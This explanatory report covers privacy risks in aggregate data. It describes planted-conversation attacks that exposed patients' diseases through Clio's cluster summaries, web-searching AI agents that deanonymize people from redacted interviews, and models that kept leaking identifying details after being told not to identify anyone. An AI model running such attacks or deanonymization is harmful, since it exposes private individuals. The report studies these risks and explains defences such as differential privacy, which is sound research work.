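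Precision, the share of the attacker's answers that are correct, is a better measure of the danger. With Claude, the attacker who may decline to answer does so for 83 of the 100 patients and is right about all of the other 17. Someone who wanted to blackmail a patient or tip off an employer could act on those answers. Only 23.5% of baseline guesses about the same 17 patients were right. The census attack was similarly unimpressive across the whole population but very accurate for the most exposed people.

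The attack gets harder as the dataset grows, because the planted conversations are less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target. In a further test where the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of targets that the attacker could answer for with Claude models fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. This is a large reduction in risk, and the pilot's samples were bigger still. But the larger dataset did not protect the remaining 2%, for whom precision was still 100%, compared with 53.2% for the baseline.

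Across the four families, Annamalai and colleagues collected 163 cluster descriptions that had revealed a patient's disease, and the model used for the final privacy check flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score for privacy, on the grounds that they contained no names and that details such as age and gender are common. Using a stronger Claude model as the checker made no difference. The checker considered each detail separately, but an attacker combines the details with what they already know about the person.

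The first step had also often failed to remove the disease before any attack began. Claude Haiku 3, the small model that wrote the answers about each conversation, kept it in 49% of those answers. Newer models may do better, and Anthropic has said it plans to keep updating the models in the system.

### Would anyone plant conversations?

Anthropic argues that planting conversations would be extremely difficult and far too much effort for the reward. It announces the dates of a study only afterwards, so an outsider doesn't know when to plant conversations or what the researchers are asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, form a tight cluster, and get past both automated and human review.

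Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot has made planting conversations more practical. An outside researcher knows the study's design and could pass it on to someone else, who could also read the published descriptions. The threat model separately covers a malicious researcher and an outsider who plants conversations, but not what they could do together.

They also point out that other groups already send Claude huge numbers of messages through fake accounts to copy its abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports a later campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges in about three months. Anthropic's later *Strengthening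 our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new defences cut the amount of harvested data by around 90 to 99%. Even if those defences stopped 99% of planted conversations, a campaign sending 3 million a day would still get 30,000 through each day.

Volume is therefore a weak obstacle for a well-funded attacker, but sampling is a stronger one. If a study samples one conversation in every hundred, the attacker needs to plant about 4,900 conversations to get 49 into the sample. That is feasible, but the target's own conversation still has a 99% chance of being left out. The attacker can't change that, so an attack on one chosen person would usually fail.

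In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant who blogs as Ted takes a similar view of the practical risk. He calls the attack a clever new version of one that researchers have known about for decades, and criticises Anthropic for presenting the design as private without properly analysing attackers. But he accepts that Clio may not need a mathematical guarantee, because Anthropic samples the conversations and, as he understood it, did not share the results publicly. The second reason doesn't apply to the pilot, whose results are public.

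The bank would have less protection than Anthropic. It would probably summarise all its call notes, so every borrower would be in the data, and the loan officers who read the summaries also write the notes.

A fixed list of categories would limit what an attacker could extract. OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT conversations sorts them into predefined labels and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues think this design is unlikely to leak free text, though planted conversations could still push a small group past the minimum. They have not tested an attack on OpenAI's system, but they found that Urania, a Clio-like system that adds noise, resisted their attack better than Clio's own privacy check did.

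### Summaries that quote people

A summary can also leak private information without any attacker, by quoting someone. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations. Software grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and summarised each one by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 had a summary that revealed at least one.

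Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (2.8%) appeared in the summaries, because each summary quoted only a few conversations. But almost every summary that could have leaked a string exposed somebody, so an operator who looked only at the percentage might wrongly think the system was fairly safe.

Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used software to remove anything that looked like an email address, phone number or postcode. This eliminated the leaks but also removed 22 of the 54 summaries. The test was easier than real use, because the software was also set to remove strings that matched the planted ones, and a real operator doesn't know in advance what the identifying details will look like. Because Mehta applied both measures at once, the experiment can't show how much the minimum group size contributed. Neither measure would reliably remove a detail such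 as "sold the town's only bakery", which can identify someone without a name or number.

### The falling cost of finding a name

Details like the bakery used to offer some protection because tracing them to a person took time. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) show that this protection is disappearing quickly. They collected profiles of 338 Hacker News users who had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, removed the direct identifiers, and gave a summary of each profile to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and did work that the team estimates could take a human investigator hours.

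These users were easier to find than most, since people who link an account to their real name are not trying hard to stay anonymous. The team also tested the agent on real interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists it was given, though the team had to judge the matches by hand.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested newer models on 822 synthetic interviews based on real people with a public presence online. The five best set-ups each identified 47 to 48% of the people, taking an average of 41 to 258 seconds per interview. Two of the five used models that anyone can download, so a company can't prevent their misuse by monitoring its own service. The models' confidence ratings were also fairly reliable. For six of the set-ups, keeping only the answers that the model marked as high-confidence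 raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

Removing names did little to stop models from identifying people. Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the person, and used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of them, usually from an ordinary description of a job, a project and a period of time.

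The success rate was much lower for a less selected group of interviews. Wen and Li searched all 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published and found 43 matches they could verify, or 3.4%.

All of these attacks start with text by or about one person. A description that truly blends 100 conversations doesn't give an agent one person to look for, which may be why the Imperial team failed with the cluster descriptions while others succeeded with Anthropic's redacted interviews. Aggregation seems to protect people better than removing names.

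If a description keeps one person's job, town and unusual problem, an operator can no longer assume that nobody will spend an afternoon working out who it is. At $1 to $4 per attempt, the Imperial team's $1,000 would pay for 250 to 1,000 searches, enough to try every suspicious detail in a large release. Anthropic's threat model already includes an attacker with capable AI models and some money to spend. An organisation that set its minimum group size with a human investigator in mind would need to reconsider it.

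Telling a model not to identify people is also unreliable. When Wen and Li added such an instruction, average identification accuracy on the 143 interviews fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it, and 58% of those answers still described the person's job, employer or other distinguishing details. A filter that only removed names would not have blocked those details.

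## Differential privacy: what added noise guarantees and what it costs

The case for an aggregate-only restriction depends on added noise being able to protect anyone whom an aggregate would otherwise expose. The reconstruction attacks show that a little noise is not enough, but too much makes the figures useless. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, lets an operator calculate how much noise a given level of protection requires.

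### The definition

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of any output. It applies to procedures that involve some randomness, such as counting defaulters and adding noise to the count. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, call a procedure M (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs:

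Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Differential privacy means that every output would be nearly as likely if any one person had left their record out. Epsilon (ε) sets how close the two probabilities must be. The table shows the largest effect one record can have when δ is 0. The last column is for a neighbour who, before seeing the output, thinks there is a 50% chance that a borrower is on the bank's list of defaulters.

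| Epsilon | Largest change in the probability of an output | Highest the neighbour's 50% can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 times | 51% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% |

Delta (δ) is an allowance for failure, and it has to be very small. A procedure that published each person's full record with probability 1 in 1,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. In a dataset of 60,000 people, it would expose about 60 of them.

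The guarantee holds whatever an attacker knows, even if they have seen or written every other record in the dataset. Planted conversations, which can defeat a minimum group size, therefore do not weaken differential privacy. The guarantee also survives any later processing. If a language model sees only the noisy figures, its output cannot reveal more about a person's record than the figures already did.

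Differential privacy limits only what a person's own record adds to the output, so a neighbour may still infer from other people's records that that person is likely to default.

### How much noise a figure needs

The amount of noise depends on the figure's sensitivity, which is the most that adding or removing one record can change it. A count of defaulters has a sensitivity of 1. The sensitivity of a salary total has no limit, because a new record could contain any salary, so the operator has to cap salaries before adding them up. If the cap is €150,000, any higher salary counts as €150,000, and the total's sensitivity is also €150,000. The cap makes the total too low whenever someone earns more, and this error does not go away in larger groups.

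The Laplace mechanism then adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The curve's height at z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b). The operator sets the scale, b, to the sensitivity divided by ε.

This satisfies the definition because adding one record changes the true total by at most the sensitivity. The curve of possible outputs therefore shifts sideways by at most that distance, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(sensitivity/b), which equals e^ε.

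### The engineers' salaries with noise

In the EDPB's example, a company revealed an engineer's €70,000 salary by publishing total salaries of €550,000 for six engineers and €480,000 for five of them. Suppose the company had capped each salary at €150,000 in the calculation and allowed a total ε of 1 for the two sums, or 0.5 each. It would have added Laplace noise with a scale of €150,000 / 0.5 = €300,000 to each sum.

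The standard deviation of Laplace noise is about 1.41 times its scale, so each sum is typically off by about €424,000. Subtracting one noisy sum from the other combines both errors, so the difference has a standard deviation of €600,000. If the company published €760,000 and €140,000, for example, a reader who subtracted them would get €620,000. A difference computed this way would fall between zero and the cap only about one time in eight.

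The noise hides the salary but makes the published totals too inaccurate to be useful. The reported payroll for the six engineers has an 8% chance of being negative.

The same noise has very little effect on the mean of a large group. With 60,000 salaries, dividing the noisy sum by 60,000 leaves an error of about €7 in the mean. The table assumes that the number of people is public.

| People in the group | Typical error in mean salary |
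|---|---|
| 6 | €70,700 |
| 60 | €7,070 |
| 600 | €707 |
| 6,000 | €71 |
| 60,000 | €7 |

To hide one salary, the noise added to a total must be at least roughly as large as a salary. That is a large share of what six people earn, so no noise that hides a salary can leave the total for such a small group useful. The total for a large group stays accurate because the same noise is a small fraction of it.

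Noise also protects the difference between two large groups, which a minimum group size cannot do. The loan officer in the earlier example found a borrower's income of €65,950 by comparing the averages for 500 and 499 people. If noise were added using the company's cap and the same split of ε, each average would be off by about €850, or 2%, which is good enough for most purposes, but the officer's estimate of the borrower's income would be off by about €600,000.

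### A budget that runs out

The ε values of separate outputs about the same people add up. Because of this rule, which Liu and colleagues call basic composition, the company had to divide its ε between two sums. The total ε that an operator will allow is called the privacy budget.

Privacy loss is smaller when the published figures cover groups that do not overlap. If the bank publishes the number of defaulters in each of 200 districts, the whole set causes no more privacy loss than one count, because each borrower lives in only one district.

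A query tool without a budget would soon fail to protect privacy. If it drew fresh noise for every answer, an officer could ask the same question 10,000 times and average the answers, cutting the error to a hundredth of its size. The tool can store its first answer and repeat it without using more of the budget, but an officer can also work out the same figure by combining answers to different questions. The tool therefore has to count every new question against the budget, including questions from the officer's colleagues.

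Suppose the bank allows a total ε of 1 for 100 questions about how many borrowers are in default. Each count gets an ε of 0.01 and is typically off by about 141 people. That error is small for a count of 9,000 defaulters across the whole bank, but it is about three times the true count in a district with 45. After the 100 questions are used up, the bank must refuse new ones or accept a weaker guarantee.

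With better accounting and a small δ, an operator can protect k answers with noise proportional to √k instead of k. If the bank answers as many questions as it has borrowers, n, the noise in each answer is then proportional to √n. The efficient reconstruction attack recovers almost the whole database when errors are below roughly that level, so no method is likely to answer that many arbitrary questions much more accurately and still protect everyone.

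### When the guarantee is weak

An operator can get more accurate figures by choosing a larger epsilon and still describe the result as differentially private. But at an epsilon of 10, the definition allows one record to make an output 22,026 times more likely. An attack may not exist, but this bound is too loose to rule one out, so the operator has to test for attacks as if there were no guarantee.

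People whose records resemble each other also get less protection. The definition compares datasets that differ by one record, but removing one member of a family of four leaves three who may share that person's address, ethnicity or inherited disease. For all four records together, the guarantee weakens from ε to 4ε. With an ε of 1, the family's records can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to 55, compared with 2.7 for one person's record.

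### The 2020 US census

From 1990 to 2010, the US Census Bureau relied mainly on swapping households' records, but after its own attack on the 2010 tables it adopted differential privacy for 2020. Damien Desfontaines, a consultant who has developed differential privacy methods, reports in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau tried several alternatives and chose the one that kept the statistics most useful while stopping the attack. By his account, the Bureau set its parameters to make the data as useful as it could at an acceptable level of protection, not to achieve a rock-solid proof.

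The Bureau added noise to the detailed figures that states use to redraw voting districts, but not to the state populations that determine how many seats each state gets in Congress. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, early tests alarmed many users, who feared the figures would be unusable for redistricting. Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the system, but the case was dropped, and mapmakers across the country used the noisy data to draw districts.

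Noise affects redistricting less than one might expect, because a district combines many blocks and their independent errors partly cancel. If 1,000 blocks each have an error with a standard deviation of three people, their total is typically off by about 95 people, not 3,000. An error of three matters much more when studying a single block of 16 residents.

The argument continued after the maps were finished. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued to force the release of new 2020 census results. A three-judge court ruled that the group had missed the deadline. The group refiled, and the new case continues to challenge a different statistical technique.

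Desfontaines thinks part of the anger came from openness about the errors. Swapping had also made earlier figures less accurate, but users could not see by how much, so they could ignore the problem. The 2020 figures were less accurate than those of 2010, and their errors were far more visible.

### The 2026 ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, prohibited noise in all new statistical products from the Bureau and from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as Department Administrative Order 216-26, ranks the methods that the two agencies may use:

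- Coarsening, such as rounding, merging groups or publishing ranges, is the preferred method.
- Suppression, meaning that the agency withholds a value, is a last resort for cases where the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.
- Noise infusion is forbidden.

The ban covers record swapping and synthetic data as well as differential privacy, because the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* counts them all as noise. The order therefore rules out the main protection used in every census since 1990. It does not affect products already public, and outside researchers working in the Bureau's secure data centres may still use noise in their own reports. The Bureau must still obey the law that makes census answers confidential.

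The order makes accurate and objective information the department's main goal. The Census Bureau says noise had raised concerns that its statistics were less accurate and trustworthy. Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's products, but did not respond when asked for examples. Brookings' *What's the noise?* adds that supporters find the older methods more transparent and easier to understand.

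Those are real advantages for large groups. An exact total for a big county is more accurate than a noisy one, and the Bureau can explain a merged age band in a sentence. The critics mainly object that figures for small groups will be missing. John Abowd, who led the move to differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening was "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically", and that most mapmakers would probably find the resulting redistricting data unusable. Abowd is defending his own system, but he has historical support, since the 1980 suppression rules could have blanked most of the 2010 redistricting tables.

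The Association of Public Data Users makes a similar case for rural areas in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026). It notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents, and that schools planning for new pupils need ages in single years, which the Bureau might have to replace with five- or ten-year bands. At a statistical conference in August, Bureau officials conceded that the Bureau could no longer publish some data it used to release, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. One official said that small groups had always been the hardest to protect and that protection also hurt them most.

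APDU also disputes that the order will make the figures more accurate, since rounding introduces its own errors. Rounding a count to the nearest 10 produces a typical error of about 2.9, compared with 2.8 for Laplace noise with an ε of 0.5, but only the noise provides a privacy guarantee.

The difference is especially important for a system that answers questions on demand. Suppose the bank's model rounds every count to the nearest 10, and 12 borrowers in some group are in default, so the model returns 10. A loan officer repeats the question, each time adding one more borrower who the officer knows is in default. At the third addition, the count reaches 15 and the model returns 20, so the officer can infer that the original count was exactly 12. With exact counts, the officer can again subtract one group from another. Nobody can query the Bureau's tables this way, because the Bureau chooses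 them in advance, but overlapping tables of rounded figures can still narrow down a hidden number.

Desfontaines concludes that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or "incredibly unsafe". That is a reasonable description of the choice for a block of 16 people, but it is too sweeping for figures about states and big cities, where groups can be merged with little loss.

### The American Community Survey

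The order soon disrupted the American Community Survey (ACS), which provides yearly figures on subjects such as income, commuting and health insurance. On 4 August the Bureau announced that it could not yet give a release date for the 2025 one-year estimates, because it was looking for methods that complied with the order. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, told the Secretary of Commerce in a September letter that the delay resulted directly from the ban.

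The Bureau released the estimates on 29 October. They were the first ACS figures since the new policy took effect, according to Census State Data Centers (2026), but they are weak evidence of what will be lost under a full ban. The one-year estimates cover only places with at least 65,000 people, and a supplementary set covers those with at least 20,000 (Census Bureau, 2026). The Bureau is also changing its methods gradually and does not expect the ACS to comply fully until 2029. Until then, it can keep using internal files that already contain noise, provided it adds no more.

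The five-year estimates will be a harder test, because they cover the small places that the one-year figures leave out. On 4 December, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing them in January 2027. It plans to publish trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for comments. A later administration could revoke the order before that census.

### Adding noise to summaries of conversations

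Clio's summaries have no mathematical guarantee. Urania, which Liu and colleagues built at Google, provides one by adding noise to counts and never letting the model that writes a summary read the conversations. It works in five steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A differentially private procedure finds the centres of clusters of similar conversations.
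3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that appear too small.
4. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and the system adds noise to the number of times each keyword occurs.
5. A model writes a description of the cluster from its most common keywords alone.

One conversation can change at most five keyword counts, by one each, and this limit gives the sensitivity needed to set the amount of noise. The keyword list must come from public data or from a privacy-preserving procedure that keeps only words shared by many conversations. A detail such as "sold the town's only bakery" is very unlikely to reach the output, even if the models ignore every privacy instruction.

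Differential privacy makes the output less detailed. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a version without privacy protection on a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how many of the unprotected version's topics Urania also captured. The ε totals below include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Setting | Total epsilon | Topics captured |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | 91% |
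| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Urania's "high privacy" setting still allows one conversation to make an output 148 times more likely, and it has lost most of the topics by that point. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Noise can also let an empty cluster through, and Urania then picks keywords at random and describes conversations that never happened.

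A language model comparing the summaries in pairs chose the private ones 62 to 70% of the time. This is poor evidence that they are useful, because both kinds scored below 1.4 out of 5 when a model rated them separately. For a conversation in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Urania's summary was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

Liu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell if one sensitive medical conversation was among 100. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified copy of Clio, where guessing would score 0.5. Urania did well at an ε of 21, where the formal guarantee offers almost no protection. But the attack barely worked on the unprotected system either, so we can't tell from this test how much the noise contributed. Urania also resisted the planted-conversation attack by Annamalai and colleagues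 better than Clio's own privacy check did, which is stronger evidence.

### Larger datasets and private tables

Google has since used Urania with a far smaller ε. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit images. Its published statistics have a combined ε of at most 0.04, yet the paper still describes roughly 800 clusters, with titles as specific as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores".

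The size of the dataset helps, for the same reason it does with salaries. Random sampling probably helps too, since most conversations never enter the study. For example, running a procedure with an ε of 1 on a random 2% of conversations gives each conversation in the full pool an ε of about 0.03. The noise still prevented the team from precisely comparing the length or complexity of people's prompts across categories.

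In both studies, the privacy guarantee covers each conversation separately, not all of a user's conversations together. A user with 50 conversations in the data could have an effective ε of 2 in the Gemini study, which is still a meaningful limit. At an ε of 5 per conversation, the same user would have an effective ε of 250 and no real guarantee. Liu and colleagues list user-level protection as an open problem.

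*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written summaries with a table. Analysts first list the questions they want to answer. A model identifies the relevant attributes, such as a patient's symptoms and the tests a doctor suggested, and SHIP sorts every conversation into categories for each attribute. It then measures how often the categories occur together, adds noise, and generates an artificial table with similar patterns. Because the guarantee still holds after later processing, analysts can query the table any number of times without using more of the privacy budget.

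Chen and colleagues gave an AI agent only each system's output and asked it factual questions about the conversations. With an ε of 1, the agent answered 63% correctly from SHIP's table and 6% from Urania's summaries. With an ε of 10, the scores were 59% and 7%, so noise was probably not the main limit on either system. The comparison favours SHIP, which the team designed for such questions, whereas Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. They also note that SHIP and their reference answers both arrange categories in three levels, which may have raised SHIP's score.

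SHIP works best when the interesting facts are common and known in advance. In one test it could not recover the order in which people moved between several topics, because each long sequence was too rare to stand out from the noise. A bank with notes from only 5,000 calls would have this problem even with much simpler facts, because many of its categories would be small. Its table could show that lost shifts were a common reason for late payments, but the noise would probably hide a cause that affected only three borrowers.

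## Predicting a person from data about other people

Even under differential privacy, other people's records can reveal something about a person. Dwork and Roth's standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), gives the example of a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a man smokes now expects to pay more for his care and may raise his premium, though the finding may also persuade him to quit.

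The smoker's insurance premium goes up by the same amount whether or not he took part in the study. Nobody has recovered his record, and the researchers could have added noise to their figures and still reached the same conclusion. The insurer needed only a general fact about smokers and the knowledge that this man smokes. The example therefore counts against the premise that harming a person requires an output about that person.

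A finding about all smokers raises every smoker's premium alike, so it is not very personal. But an insurer whose system answers questions about any group could ask about smokers who share a particular man's age, job and postcode, and the answer would fit him much more closely.

### Which group a person belongs to

A reference class is the group whose average someone uses to say something about one of its members. A smoker may also be 40 years old, a keen runner and the son of parents who lived past 90. Each trait puts him in a group with its own cancer rate, and so does every combination of traits. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the reference class problem.

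In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek separates the question of whether there is a single fact about how likely a particular man is to get cancer from the question of which class an insurer should use to set his price. Hájek argues that the reference class problem arises in some form under all the main interpretations of probability, not just the one that treats probabilities as frequencies. He considers conditional probabilities basic, so in his view "this man's probability of cancer" has no definite meaning until someone supplies a condition, such as being a 40-year-old smoker.

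An insurer that tries to solve this problem by narrowing the class eventually reaches a class of one person, which has no useful statistics. In practice, people stop narrowing when the data run out, so the class they use depends partly on how many records they have.

In *On Individual Risk* (2017), the statistician Philip Dawid compares giving each person their group's rate with making forecasts about individuals and checking them against groups. The usual check is calibration, which requires, for example, that about 30% of borrowers given a 30% risk of default do default. Two calibrated forecasters can still disagree about the same person. If 5% of all borrowers default, a forecaster who gives everyone a 5% risk is calibrated, and so is one who uses more details and correctly gives some borrowers 31% and others 4%. Dawid shows that forecasters who use the same information and pass every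 calibration check that a computer could carry out must come to agree in the long run. A person's risk is then well defined, but only relative to the information the forecasters use.

### Narrowing the group to fit an applicant

Suppose the bank's model reports default rates for any group of at least 20 borrowers. A loan officer has an application from a self-employed woman of 29 who rents her home and has never borrowed from the bank. The officer asks five questions, none of which mentions her:

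| Group | Borrowers | In default | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 180,000 | 9,000 | 5% |
| Borrowers in her district | 900 | 81 | 9% |
| Those who also rent their home | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| Those who are also self-employed | 110 | 22 | 20% |
| Those who are also aged 25 to 34 | 42 | 13 | 31% |

Every answer is true and describes a group that meets the minimum size. The officer can't recover the applicant's loan record from the answers, because the bank has none for her. But the officer now has a number that depends on her traits and can use it like a credit score, to rank her against other applicants.

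Moderate noise would hardly affect this. If the bank added Laplace noise with an ε of 1 to the last count, the count would typically be off by 1.4 borrowers, and the default rate by about three percentage points. If 100 questions had to share that ε, the typical error would be 141 borrowers, which would make the answer for a group of 42 meaningless. A tight privacy budget can therefore prevent useful answers about very small groups, though the officer has other ways to get a score.

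The 31% is a rough estimate. With a sample of 42, the usual 95% range for the long-run rate among people like these is 19% to 46%. An officer who tries many combinations will also find some high rates by luck. If the real rate were 20%, about one in 16 groups of 42 people would still show 13 or more defaults.

The applicant belongs to other groups too. Say she has held a savings account at the bank for five years, and only 6 (4%) of the 150 borrowers in her district with such an account are in default. Both 4% and 31% are correct, and the officer can choose either. Asking about borrowers who belong to both groups might show which figure is closer, but if there are only eight of them, the system must refuse because the group is below the minimum size. The rule therefore still lets the officer judge her by a group, and it can block the figure that would have corrected the judgement.

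### Query tools and trained models as individual predictors

A credit scoring model uses a person's traits to estimate their probability of default. A loan officer can get the same kind of estimate from a query tool that reports the share of a group in default, by describing the group with the traits listed on an applicant's form. A system that answers arbitrary questions of this form is therefore an individual predictor, even though each of its answers is an aggregate.

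The officer could ask about every combination of traits once and keep the answers as a scorecard for future applicants, rather than asking about each applicant separately. Ten yes-or-no traits, such as renting or being self-employed, produce 1,024 combinations. With 180,000 borrowers, the average combination covers about 176 people, so many combinations would meet the minimum group size.

Linear regression needs far fewer questions. It gives each applicant a score of the form

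score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀x₁₀

where each x is 1 if the applicant has that trait and 0 if not, and the b's are weights. The standard method, least squares, picks the weights that make the squared errors on past borrowers as small as possible. With yes-or-no traits, the solution depends on only 67 counts:

- the number of borrowers (1 count)
- the number with each trait (10)
- the number with each pair of traits (45)
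- the number in default (1)
- the number in default with each trait (10)

An officer who can get these counts can calculate the weights on a laptop and score anyone who applies. For common traits the counts are in the thousands, so noise is much less of an obstacle here than with the group of 42. If the bank split a total ε of 1 evenly among the 67 counts, each would typically be off by about 95 people, which is about 2% of a count of 4,000.

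The 11 weights are an aggregate because they describe a pattern across 180,000 borrowers and contain nobody's record. The same is true of a larger trained model if it has not memorised any records. The EDPB describes AI models as data aggregated to represent correlations in the original information. It warns that someone can prompt such a model with details about a person and get new information about them. If an aggregate-only restriction allows the release of every aggregate, it allows the release of a scoring model.

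A method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding works like this with census data. It predicts a person's race or ethnicity from the make-up of their census block and how common their surname is in each ethnic group. Suppose that a block is 20% Hispanic, and that one Hispanic person in 200 has a certain surname, compared with one in 20,000 other people. Among a million people with the block's ethnic make-up, 1,000 Hispanic people and 40 others would have the surname. A resident with that name is therefore Hispanic with a probability of about 96%. Two aggregates raised the estimate from 20% to 96%, and neither needs to include that resident. (The calculation assumes that, within each ethnic group, people with this surname are no more likely than others to live in this block.)

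In 2021, Kenny and colleagues tested the method on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. They found that predictions based on trial census data, with noise added under differential privacy to protect the records, were about as accurate as those based on the published 2010 data. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) cite this finding in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*.

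### When patterns between areas reverse between people

The officer's five questions were all about borrowers who share the applicant's traits. People also predict from coarser figures, such as averages for whole areas, and these can point in the wrong direction.

In a classic 1950 paper, the sociologist W. S. Robinson used the 1930 US census to show that a correlation across groups can have the opposite sign from the correlation across individuals. Among people aged ten and over, about 10% of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3% of those born in the United States. This gave a weak positive correlation, about 0.12, between being foreign-born and being illiterate. Across the 48 states, however, the correlation was about −0.5, because states with a larger share of foreign-born residents tended to have lower illiteracy rates.

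Robinson called a correlation across areas an ecological correlation. For immigration and illiteracy, it had the opposite sign from the correlation among individuals because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Comparing areas can also exaggerate a real pattern. Robinson found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.20 among individuals but 0.95 across nine large regions.

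The bank's officer could make the same mistake by concluding from district totals that self-employed borrowers are safer. Suppose 10% of borrowers in East district are self-employed and 10.1% of all borrowers there default, while in West district 40% are self-employed and 5.2% of all borrowers default. The self-employed could still default more often than everyone else in both districts, at 20% against 9% in East and 10% against 2% in West. West's borrowers would then be safer for other reasons, such as a stronger local economy.

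An officer can avoid this error by asking for default rates by employment status within each district. But an officer who can ask for finer breakdowns can also score individual applicants. People can judge individuals from coarse aggregates, which can mislead them, or from detailed ones, which make their judgements more accurate. Even the correct individual-level rate is weak evidence about one person. For example, about 90% of the immigrants in Robinson's data could read and write, so knowing that someone was an immigrant was little reason to think they were illiterate.

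### What a warfarin model revealed about patients

Doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on their genes. Researchers have therefore published formulas that predict the dose. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues tested whether someone could run such a formula backwards to learn a patient's genes. They fitted a linear regression to the records of 2,644 patients and set aside 853 others for comparison.

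The attacker has the formula and knows a patient's real dose and some background, such as age, height, weight and race. The target is the patient's version of a gene called VKORC1, which comes in three combinations. The attack has three steps:

1. Put each of the three combinations into the formula, along with the known details, to get a predicted dose.
2. Compare each predicted dose with the real one.
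3. Choose the combination that best explains the real dose, taking into account how common each one is.

Fredrikson and colleagues called this model inversion. The attack was right up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common combination. A model trained directly to predict the gene did only about five percentage points better than the attack. For another gene, CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than guessing the most common version, which was right for 75% of patients.

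The team also ran the attack on the 853 patients whose records had not gone into the formula, and it was only three points less accurate for them. So about 19 of the 22 points the attacker gained on VKORC1 did not depend on whether the patient's own record was in the data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) likewise observes that model inversion in general works exactly the same way whether or not the model's developers used the person's record.

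Fredrikson and colleagues treat the three points as a leak about the patients in the data, and their result held up across 100 other ways of splitting the patients. Francis and Wagner (*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures*, 2024) call the difference negligible and conclude that the attack reveals no privacy weakness. They propose that researchers compare every attack with the best predictions an attacker could make about people outside the dataset. The three points seem to be a real leak, but a very small one compared with what the formula reveals about any warfarin patient.

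Without such a baseline, researchers can mistake ordinary prediction or prior knowledge for a leak. Francis and Wagner cite a 2017 study by Xu and colleagues, who reconstructed phone users' movements from counts of phones in each area, with a reported accuracy of 73 to 91%. The study suggested that an attacker could pick out most people from their home and workplace alone. Someone who spends ten hours a day at home and eight at work is in those two places 75% of the time, so an attacker who already knows both could reach much of the reported accuracy without learning anything new. Francis and Wagner could not get the original data to check this explanation.

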